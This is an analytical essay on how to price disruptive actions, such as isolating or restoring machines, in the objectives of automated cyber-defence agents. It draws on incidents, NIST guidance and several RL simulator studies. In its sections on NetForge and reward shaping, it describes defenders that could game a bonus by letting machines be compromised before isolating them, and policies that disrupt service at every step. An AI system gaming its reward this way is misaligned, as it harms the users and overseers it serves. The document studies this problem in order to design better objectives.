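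The Colonial Pipeline shutdown was closer to a pure precaution. Colonial's pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, the company found ransomware on its business network and stopped the pipeline within hours. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month that the company did so to keep the malware from reaching the systems that control the flow of fuel. The company restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

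During the five days that Colonial's pipeline was shut down, drivers queued for petrol and thousands of filling stations ran out, partly because people bought more than they needed. Colonial lost income from carrying fuel and paid a ransom of about \$4.4m. Its accounts did not include the hours drivers spent queuing or the shifts people missed for lack of petrol. An objective based on those accounts would have priced stopping the pipeline far too low, although a successful attack on its controls could have hurt the public much more than the shutdown did.

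After examining the company's preparations, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of \$986,400 in May 2022. It alleged that a failure to plan for manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national impact. The regulator was criticising how long the halt lasted, not the decision to halt. Isolation has a lower operating cost for a company that can restart by hand, so that company can justify isolating on weaker evidence.

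### Official criteria for containment

The best-known official list of what to weigh comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second revision of its incident-handling guide, from 2012, gives six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage to resources and theft of them;
- the need to preserve evidence;
- the availability of services, including those provided to outside parties;
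- the time and resources that the strategy needs;
- how fully the strategy contains the attack;
- how long the solution will last, from a few hours to permanently.

NIST withdrew that edition in April 2025, when it published the third revision. The new edition organises its recommendations around NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk and leaves much of the practical detail to other resources, because NIST judged that methods change too quickly for a fixed document. Many organisations' response plans still follow the 2012 list, which remains a useful checklist.

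The guide does not weight its six criteria, so two hospitals could apply them all correctly to the same server and reach opposite decisions. The criterion closest to an externality is service to outside parties, and it does not mention risk to life.

The 2012 guide also warns that containment can trigger damage. A malicious program may check regularly that it can reach another machine, and encrypt or overwrite the disk when the check fails. Isolating a server infected with such a program can increase the harm from the attack, so the second premise of the argument for disconnection can fail in this case too.

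### Patients, consent and stolen records

In a hospital, the people harmed by an outage did not choose the risk. A patient waiting for a blood result cannot usually switch to another laboratory, and the security team does not ask the ward before isolating a server. The people whose records are on that server did not agree to have them stolen, either. Lack of consent is therefore not a reason to prefer either isolating the server or leaving it connected. In both cases the hospital is choosing on behalf of others, and it cannot treat their losses as its own to accept.

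A theft spreads its harm over tens of thousands of people, most of whom may never notice, while a delayed result can kill one person. Adding up expected losses ignores this difference. Some people would give the patient extra weight because of it, and others would object that a small harm to enough people eventually matters more.

Data theft can harm the people whose records are stolen. In Finland in 2020, a blackmailer with records from the Vastaamo psychotherapy centre demanded money from individual patients, who had to fear that what they had told their therapists would be published. An attack can also endanger patients directly. Ransomware that locks a laboratory system delays results for much longer than a planned outage of a few hours, so disconnecting a server may protect lives better than leaving it connected.

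The distinction between doing harm and allowing it has some force when the defender is a stranger to the victims, but less when the defender is a hospital, which has a duty both to treat its patients and to protect their records. This weakens the argument that the hospital is more responsible for harm it causes by disconnecting a server than for harm a criminal causes by stealing data from it.

### One hospital decision under four rules

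Suppose an alarm suggests that an attacker may control the server that sends blood results to the wards. The hospital can leave the server connected, block its traffic to the outside world, or isolate it completely for six hours. The estimates below are invented and account for the chance that the alarm is false.

| Option | Chance of serious harm to a patient | Expected records stolen |
|---|---|---|
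| Leave connected | 1.5% | 20,000 |
| Block outside traffic | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| Isolate | 2.0% | 0 |

Leaving the server connected is worse than blocking for both the chance of serious harm and the number of records affected, because ransomware could lock the laboratory. That leaves blocking or isolating, a trade-off between a one-point difference in the chance of serious harm and 6,000 records.

A weighted sum puts stolen records and serious harms on one scale. If a stolen record counts as £10 and a serious harm as £2m, blocking has an expected cost of £80,000 (£20,000 for serious harm and £60,000 for stolen records) and isolating has one of £40,000, so the hospital isolates. If a serious harm counts as £10m, the expected costs are £160,000 and £200,000, so it blocks. The two are equal at £6m, where one serious harm counts as much as 600,000 stolen records. The advantage of this rule is that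 anyone can see and dispute that exchange rate.

With a hard limit, the hospital minimises stolen records but refuses any option whose chance of serious harm is above a set level. It blocks if the limit is 1.5% and isolates if the limit is 2%. If the limit is 0.9%, no option is acceptable, but the software still has to choose one. A limit that counted only harm from interventions would avoid that problem, but it would ignore the harm from ransomware.

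A strict priority order puts patients first and considers records only to break a tie. Here the result is to block. The result would be the same if the chance of harm from isolating were 1.01%, and the hospital would then give up 6,000 records to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of harm. That treats one serious harm as worth more than 60 million records. Few people would object to the principle, but no hospital can estimate these risks to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the choice would depend on errors in the estimates. Treating small differences as ties helps, but someone must then decide what counts as small.

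Human approval leaves the decision to a person, who may have information that the software lacks. If the duty doctor knows that the laboratory can report urgent results by phone, the chance of harm from isolating might fall to 0.5%. Isolation would then be best for both patients and records. The people Nyberg and colleagues tested had a similar advantage over software with false alarms.

The drawback of requiring approval is delay, typically about half an hour in the simulated attacks described earlier. The hospital can block outside traffic while it waits, since that is better than leaving the server connected whatever the weights. It also has to decide who approves, because a security analyst may know nothing about the patients and a doctor may know nothing about the attack. If nobody answers during the night, an automatic policy still determines what the software does next.

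| Rule | Choice in this example | What someone has to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Isolates at £2m per serious harm, blocks at £10m | The exchange rate |
| Hard limit | Blocks at 1.5%, isolates at 2% | The limit, and what to do if nothing meets it |
| Strict priority | Blocks | The order, and how close counts as a tie |
| Human approval | Depends on what the approver knows | Who decides, and the default if nobody does |

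For a server like this one, it would be sensible to combine them. The software would block at once, ask a named clinician about isolation, and have a limit on how long it could isolate the server without an answer. A weighted sum suits the hospital's office laptops better, because a mistake there wastes money and time but doesn't put anyone's treatment at risk.

### Whether the costs belong on one scale

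Lee and colleagues doubted that such costs can all be measured in one unit. They cite earlier work on risk which found that attempts to quantify every factor usually give misleading results, because some factors do not reduce to dollars or any other common unit. They contrast intrusion detection with credit-card fraud, where the costs of the investigation and the fraud are both known sums of money. Philosophers call values with no common measure incommensurable. On this view, the question of how many stolen records equal one death has no correct answer, and answering 600,000 makes a moral judgement look like a measurement.

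The usual reply to objections against naming a figure is that the hospital has to act, and whatever it does implies a trade-off. If it blocks, it accepts an expected theft of 6,000 records to avoid a one-percentage-point chance of serious harm, which treats that harm as at least as bad as the theft of 600,000 records. Declining to name a figure doesn't remove this trade-off, but makes it harder to notice. Health services already weigh money against years of healthy life when they decide which drugs to fund, and many people are uncomfortable with this but don't think the services should stop.

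Lee and colleagues' method partly supports the reply. To compare damage with the cost of responding, they suggest first deciding which attacks to ignore, then choosing numbers that produce that result. If scans deserve no response and their damage is set at 2, the response cost has to be higher, say 20. The numbers therefore reflect a decision already made by other means. They help apply that decision consistently to other cases, but they are not evidence that it was right.

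Consistency is the strongest reason to write an exchange rate down. Suppose the hospital blocks in the case above, and a week later isolates a different server, accepting an extra one-percentage-point chance of serious harm to save only 2,000 records. If it had isolated the first server and blocked on the second, the total risk to patients would have been the same and the expected theft would have been 4,000 records smaller. This argument does not depend on a price in pounds or any view about what a record is worth.

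Someone who thinks these costs are incommensurable could reply that the cases may differ in ways the two columns leave out. Perhaps the second server held psychiatric notes, or the patients at risk there had agreed to a delay. The reply is fair if someone can name the difference, which the objective can then include, but it is less convincing if the cases differ only in who was on duty.

The reply is also slightly overstated. A single choice reveals only a bound, such as "at least 600,000", and a strict priority order is a consistent policy that no finite exchange rate reproduces in every possible case. So the hospital can have a policy without a price list. But any policy will impose some harm or expense on someone, and a patient or a regulator could reasonably ask to see which of these the hospital has chosen to accept.

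## Wrong prices, and whether prices are needed at all

Training a defender in a simulator requires an objective, so the simulator's developers usually supply a default price list. Bates and colleagues reproduce most of Yawning Titan's list. A defender that takes one action per step also gives up the reward for waiting whenever it does something else, and the last column accounts for this loss.

| Action | Reward | Cost compared with waiting |
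|---|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 | 10.5 |
| Add a fake node | −8 | 8.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 | 1.5 |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 | 1 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 | 1 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a node | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait | +0.5 | 0 |

On this list, one isolation carries the same penalty as ten restorations, or seven when both are measured relative to waiting. That could be about right for a file server that a whole office needs. It is probably wrong for an idle laptop, whose owner might rather lose the connection for an hour than have the machine wiped. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and note that they have no clear justification.

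The list also includes a score for the state of the network. Once the attacker holds more than 30% of the nodes, the defender loses one point per compromised node at each step. On a network of ten nodes, the defender loses nothing when three are compromised, but 4 points per step when a fourth is. If the attacker holds three nodes and cannot reach a fourth, the defender scores highest by waiting, which earns 0.5 points per step, even if one of the three is the billing server.

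Reducing a node's vulnerability earns four times the reduction, so a reduction of more than 0.25 scores better than waiting, even when there is no attacker.

### When the price is too high

In the ten-machine example, isolating a machine has an operating cost of 5, and isolating each of the two risky machines prevents an expected loss of 30. If the objective charges 40 per isolation, the defender isolates nothing, and the expected loss is 76, compared with 26 under the correct price. With no price at all, the defender isolates all ten machines at a cost of 50, so the excessive price is worse here than no price.

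In general, a wrong price changes the decision only for machines whose expected loss lies between the true operating cost, $c$, and the price, $c'$. The extra cost is

$$\sum_{i \,:\, p_iL \text{ between } c \text{ and } c'} |\,p_iL - c\,|.$$

A price of 40 leaves the two risky machines connected and adds 2 × (30 − 5) = 50 to the total loss. A price of zero isolates the eight safer machines and adds 8 × (5 − 2) = 24. If the network had 17 or more safer machines, a price of zero would be the worse mistake.

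A price that is too high may also be harder to notice than one that is too low. When a defender disconnects the whole office, someone complains within minutes. A defender that never isolates anything looks the same as one that has had no reason to, until a serious attack occurs. A designer can check for this in a simulator by gradually lowering the price and watching when the policy changes. In the example, the policy changes only at 30 and 2, so the designer only has to judge whether the real operating cost lies between those two values.

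Price lists can assign very different prices to the same action. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of 15 machines in which the defender could add a decoy, remove one or wait. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to revise a price list written by security experts so that the defender would be more proactive.

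| Price list | Add a decoy | Wait | Decoy compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Language model, version 1 | +20 | −5 | +25 |
| Language model, version 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

These are the immediate rewards, and version 1 also adds a recurring reward of 2 points for a decoy. The upkeep of a decoy did not change between the lists, so the new numbers can't be estimates of it. They reflect how often the designer wants the defender to use decoys. Mukherjee and colleagues report that rewards designed this way can lead to effective defences, but a defender trained on version 1 has a reason to add decoys even when they aren't worth their upkeep.

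### Paying for correct isolations

A designer worried about inaction could reward the defender for isolating compromised machines. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator with such a bonus. Three defenders each protect one zone of a network with 15 to 30 active machines. In the ransomware scenario, a defender gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Every action also carries a small penalty.

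Leaving out the fee, isolating a machine gains points on average when

$$5b > 2(1-b),$$

where $b$ is the probability that the attacker controls it. The threshold is 2/7, or about 29%, for a spare laptop and a busy server alike.

The bonus also makes it more attractive to wait until a machine is compromised before isolating it. Suppose a clean machine has a 50% chance of being compromised, the defender would notice at once, and the penalty for a compromise is $D$. Isolating the machine now loses 2 points. Waiting, and isolating it only if it is compromised, has an expected reward of $0.5\,(5 - D)$. Isolating early is better only if $D$ is greater than 9. Without the bonus, it would be better whenever $D$ was greater than 4. For any penalty between 4 and 9, the bonus therefore makes waiting the better choice. If the penalty is below 5 and the defender loses few points by cleaning and reconnecting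 the machine, it could even gain points by repeating the cycle.

Jankowski reports the points for isolation but not the penalty for a compromise, so it is unclear whether a defender would gain in practice by letting an attack succeed before isolating the machine. The simulator's timing could make the problem worse. One type of exploit takes five steps to complete, while isolation takes one step and cancels any attack still in progress on the machine. A defender that isolates the machine during those five steps stops the attack while the machine is still clean. Taken literally, the rules deduct 2 points for this but award 5 for isolating the machine after the exploit succeeds.

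NetForge also adds harmless background events to the security logs, to prevent a policy of isolating every machine. These events make real attacks harder to identify, but they can't discourage isolation on their own. Without the 2-point deduction for isolating a clean machine, a defender would lose nothing by acting on false alarms. The events also don't represent users whose work fails when their machine is isolated, because NetForge writes them directly to the logs.

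Jankowski trained a defender on a simplified version of the simulator, and its average reward rose from 0.13 to 0.71. The defender could have earned that increase by preventing compromises or by collecting bonuses after them. NetForge reports service uptime and the numbers of compromised and isolated machines, which could show the difference. In ten runs with a scripted attacker and a scripted defender, the averages were 2.3 compromised machines and 90.4% uptime. In a separate test of how well a defender avoids isolating clean machines, a defender that acted at random scored high because doing nothing counts as safe.

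### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but this can accidentally change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. Similarly, a defence program rewarded for isolating compromised machines could let machines be compromised so that it can isolate them.

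Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number, $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, most of these terms cancel:

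$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

For example, suppose each compromised machine has a potential of −5 and there is no discounting. The defender loses 5 points when a machine is compromised and gains 5 when it restores the machine, so allowing a compromise and then reversing it earns nothing overall. If the defender only received a bonus of 5 for the restoration, it would gain 5 points each time it repeated the cycle.

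This form of reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't stop a defender from disconnecting the whole network if that was already the best policy. Suppose a designer gives each isolated machine a potential of −5 to discourage isolation. The defender loses 5 points when it isolates a machine and gets them back when it reconnects the machine or the episode ends. A price on isolation can change the best policy only because the defender does not get it back.

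Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy for the original objective, unless the designer knows more about the problem. This is a reason to avoid bonuses meant only to help learning, but not action prices, which a designer adds because the original objective is wrong. A designer could price actions at their operating cost and also add a potential to help the optimiser learn. Bates and colleagues caution that it is still unknown whether a suitable potential exists when the defender can observe only part of the network.

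### Five objectives, with and without action prices

Designers can also leave out action prices and reward only the goal. A dense reward scores many states and actions at every step, while a sparse one scores only a few states that represent the goal. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward, network size and order of play, and tested each defender in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

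In Yawning Titan, the machines formed a line, and the attacker always entered at the same point. The attacker attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan, restore a machine or place a decoy. For each step, the paper counts the highest number of machines compromised at any point in that step, and the table gives the average of these counts. The averages cover three orders of play: attacker first, defender first and random.

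| Reward | Points at each step | Compromised, all network sizes | Compromised, 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network (sparse) | +1 if the attacker holds nothing | 2.69 | 9.75 |
| Total loss (sparse) | −1 if the attacker holds everything | 10.29 | 26.76 |
| Clean network and total loss (sparse) | Both of the above | 2.00 | 6.58 |
| Count (dense) | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 17.78 |
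| Priced (dense) | As for count, and −0.5 per restoration, −0.25 per decoy | 6.21 | 16.06 |

The two sparse rewards for a clean network did best, and their advantage grew with network size. On two machines, defenders using these rewards averaged 0.60 and 0.92 compromises, while the priced defenders averaged 0.85. The total-loss reward did badly because a defender that improves even slightly stops losing the whole network and then receives no further guidance.

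The pattern held with a second learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. The two successful sparse rewards averaged 1.48 and 1.12 compromises, compared with 3.80 for the count and 5.44 for the priced reward. The sparse rewards' advantage did not come from using positive numbers either. On ten machines, subtracting one point from the clean-network reward at every step, which made the best possible score zero, made little difference. Adding a constant to the count to make it positive did not make it match the sparse rewards.

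Random order was much harder for the defender, because the attacker could sometimes act twice in a row. On 50 machines, compromises averaged 18 with the better sparse reward and 31 with the priced one. The best training run with that sparse reward averaged only 0.94, far below the overall average of 18, so some runs can fail badly even with a good reward. The best priced run averaged 27.

### How often the defenders restored machines

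Bates and colleagues also report that defenders with sparse rewards used restoration sparingly, although their rewards did not penalise it. The action counts in the paper's appendices support this in some settings and contradict it in others. The table gives the average number of restorations in 100 steps.

| Setting | Clean network | Clean network and total loss | Count | Priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
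| Yawning Titan, attacker first | 100 | 100 | 88 | 81 |
| Yawning Titan, defender first | 0.6 | 33 | 60 | 41 |
| Yawning Titan, random order | 59 | 74 | 89 | 81 |
| MiniCAGE | 66 | 75 | Not tested | 86 |

When the attacker moved first, the defenders with the two successful sparse rewards restored a machine at every step. The attacker took a machine in 90% of steps and the defender recovered it immediately, so the average number of compromises was 0.90, the lowest possible in this setting. On a real network, this policy would mean wiping a machine at every step for as long as the attack lasted.

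When the defender moved first, the clean-network defenders almost stopped restoring machines, but only because they placed a decoy in 99 of the 100 steps. In all three orders of play, they intervened at nearly every step. Scanning would have left the network undisturbed, but their reward did not favour it.

The count and the priced reward differ only in their action prices, so comparing them is the most direct test of pricing. In Yawning Titan, adding prices reduced restorations by between 7 and 19 per episode, but the defenders used nearly all of those steps to place decoys, which have half the price. Pricing therefore shifted the defenders towards the lower-priced action without making them intervene much less. The average number of compromises hardly changed, at 6.29 without prices and 6.21 with them.

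The study does not test disconnection, because none of these defenders could isolate a machine. If they could have, isolating the entry machine early and then cleaning it would have scored about as well under the clean-network reward as restoring a machine at every step. Isolating all 50 machines would also have scored about as well.

### Bad objectives and bad learning

The priced reward's poor results in Yawning Titan do not show that its prices were wrong. Restoring a machine at every step keeps the end-of-step count at zero, so under the priced reward this policy loses only the fees, 50 points per episode. The defenders trained on the priced reward lost 658 points on average when the attacker moved first, so they had missed a policy that was far better by their own objective. The defenders trained on the count missed it too, losing 493 points when it would have lost none.

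The sparse rewards therefore made a good policy easier to find. Bates and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards work partly because every episode begins with a clean network, so the defender earns rewards from the start and has to learn how to keep them. This is a strong reason to train with a sparse reward, but it doesn't help a designer decide what to include in the goal. If the goal leaves out lost service, a reward that is easier to learn makes the optimiser more likely to find a policy that destroys service.

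The same distinction matters in MiniCAGE, where the priced reward is the standard one from CAGE 2. The priced defenders restored machines 86 times per episode and lost about 99 points. The best defenders in the CAGE 2 competition lost only 11 to 14 points over 100 steps against the same attacker, so they can't have restored machines more than 14 times. MiniCAGE's corrections to the simulator may explain part of the gap, but the priced defenders were probably far from the best policy for their prices, and Bates and colleagues did not tune the learning settings. The sparse rewards led to fewer restorations than priced defenders that were probably poorly trained, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

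The defenders also differed in which machines they restored. Those with the clean-network reward made 63 of their 66 restorations on user machines, while the priced defenders made 57 of their 86 on enterprise machines. Bates and colleagues suggest that the fee caused this. The fee for restoring a user machine equals the penalty for leaving it compromised for ten steps, so restoring it looks like poor value, even though the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the factory's server. An optimiser that looked far enough ahead would count the later damage, but these defenders may not have learned to.

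The sparse rewards kept the attacker away from the more important machines. The attacker had full control of enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode on average, compared with 22 times under the priced reward. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Disruption was even more frequent under the two sparse rewards that penalised it, at 2.56 times per episode for the one that also rewarded a clean network and 4.93 for the one that did not. A factory manager might accept 20 more restorations to avoid one extra stoppage in every four episodes.

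The number of compromises differed much less, at 1.29 per step for the clean-network reward and 1.41 for the priced one. In the worst 5% of cases, the clean-network reward had more, at 3.11 against 2.02. On CAGE 2's own price list, the median defender trained with the clean-network reward lost 0.97 points per step, and the median priced one lost 1.09. The average loss was higher for the clean-network reward, at 1.37 against 0.99, because it sometimes failed badly. These averages are hard to reconcile with the action counts, which imply a loss of only about 0.7 points per step for the clean-network defenders, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

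### Putting service into a sparse reward

Hicks and colleagues draw their advice on rewards from an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They recommend that designers justify and document every reward, and check whether it makes very different events equivalent, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server. They prefer sparse rewards tied to the goal over detailed price lists, but the goal has to be reachable during training, and they say that starting on a small network and moving to larger ones may help.

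The workshop's preference for sparse rewards does not independently support the findings of Bates and colleagues, because Hicks and Bates led both papers and the workshop paper cites their earlier work on this point. But the workshop's goal also includes keeping the system working for its users, so a reward for a clean network alone covers only part of that goal.

A sparse reward could give one point only when the attacker holds no machine and every user can work, so disconnecting the office would earn nothing. The simulator would need users who depend on the machines, and Hicks and colleagues suggest basing the users' activity on real logs where possible. If some policy keeps the network clean and everyone working throughout, the optimiser can search for it without a price for any action.

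Prices become necessary when the defender can't keep the network both secure and fully available. Suppose the office laptop is infected and the defender has to isolate it for five steps while staff clean it. The office loses the point at each of those steps because the laptop's owner can't work. Isolating the other three machines as well would lose no more points. The reward is the same whether one person has no laptop or the whole office is closed, so full disconnection ties for the best score during those five steps. To avoid this tie, the objective has to penalise a larger outage more than a smaller one. To choose between a small outage and a small risk of compromise, it needs an exchange rate between them.

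Hicks and colleagues also advise against judging a defender by its reward alone. They recommend recording which machines the attacker reaches, where the defender acts and how often. In Yawning Titan, for example, a defender scored a perfect 100 points for a clean network but also made 100 restorations, which the score did not reflect.

### Changing priorities after training

A designer who is unsure of the right exchange rate benefits from being able to change it without retraining the defender. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a way to do this at the software company Kitware. They used a version of CAGE 2 to which earlier researchers had added three important servers: a login server, a database server and a front-end server. They left these servers out of the standard reward, so a defender trained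 on it did not protect them.

An operator could then tell the defender to put confidentiality, integrity or availability first. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who should not see it, integrity means preventing unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping services running. A second policy, $\pi_{\text{align}}$, favoured actions that protected the servers relevant to that priority. The defender mixed it with the original policy, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$:

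$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}.$$

The defender follows its original training at $\alpha = 0$ and only the new priority at $\alpha = 1$. An adaptive version switches to $\alpha = 1$ when it detects that an attack has affected one of the relevant servers, and back to 0 when the servers are safe. For comparison, the researchers trained other defenders with a bonus of up to 3 points for each action that served the priority.

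The bonus worked on the smallest network but failed as the network grew. The table shows the share of steps in which defenders trained with a bonus of 3 chose an action that served the priority. The attacker searched the network for the important servers.

| Machines | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| 31 | 72% | 89% | 87% |
| 46 | 55% | 74% | 6% |
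| 61 | 6% | 21% | 0% |

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too weak compared with the main reward as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. They tested no bonus above 3, so a larger one might have kept working with more actions. By contrast, the shares stayed at 100% for $\alpha = 1$ and at 51% or 52% for the adaptive version on every network. This stability is partly a result of the design, since a defender with $\alpha = 1$ always takes its actions from the policy that serves the priority.

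The share of steps with a suitable action can also be misleading. With confidentiality as the priority on 61 machines, the defenders trained with the bonus chose a suitable action in only 6% of steps. Yet they reduced the harm to the three servers from 0.61 to 0.35 on the paper's scale, almost as much as the adaptive version, which reduced it to 0.32. With availability as the priority, the defenders trained with the bonus did fail, as the next table shows. Rewards closer to zero and lower harm scores are better.

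| Defender | 16 machines: reward | 16 machines: harm | 61 machines: reward | 61 machines: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Original training | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Trained with a bonus of 3 | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | −5,492 | 0.09 | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |

Changing priorities after training protected the three servers on both networks but left the other machines much worse off. On the 61-machine network, both $\alpha = 1$ and the adaptive version scored worse on the standard reward than a defender that only watched. Restoration fees explain very little of this, because a defender can restore at most one machine per step and an episode lasts 500 steps. Nearly all the loss came from attacks on machines the defender had stopped protecting.

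The reward also worsens faster as $\alpha$ increases. With confidentiality as the priority on 16 machines, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 worsened the reward by about 400 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 worsened it by another 2,700. The weight $\alpha$ is also an exchange rate, because it sets how much of the network's general defence the operator gives up to protect three servers. The operator can change $\alpha$ during an attack but still has to choose a value.

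This system's availability measure counts only the service interruptions that the attacker causes, so putting availability first does not make the defender less disruptive. Restoring a compromised server counts as protecting its availability, even though this takes the server offline for a step. An operator who chose this priority to keep the office working could end up with a defender that restores compromised servers more often.
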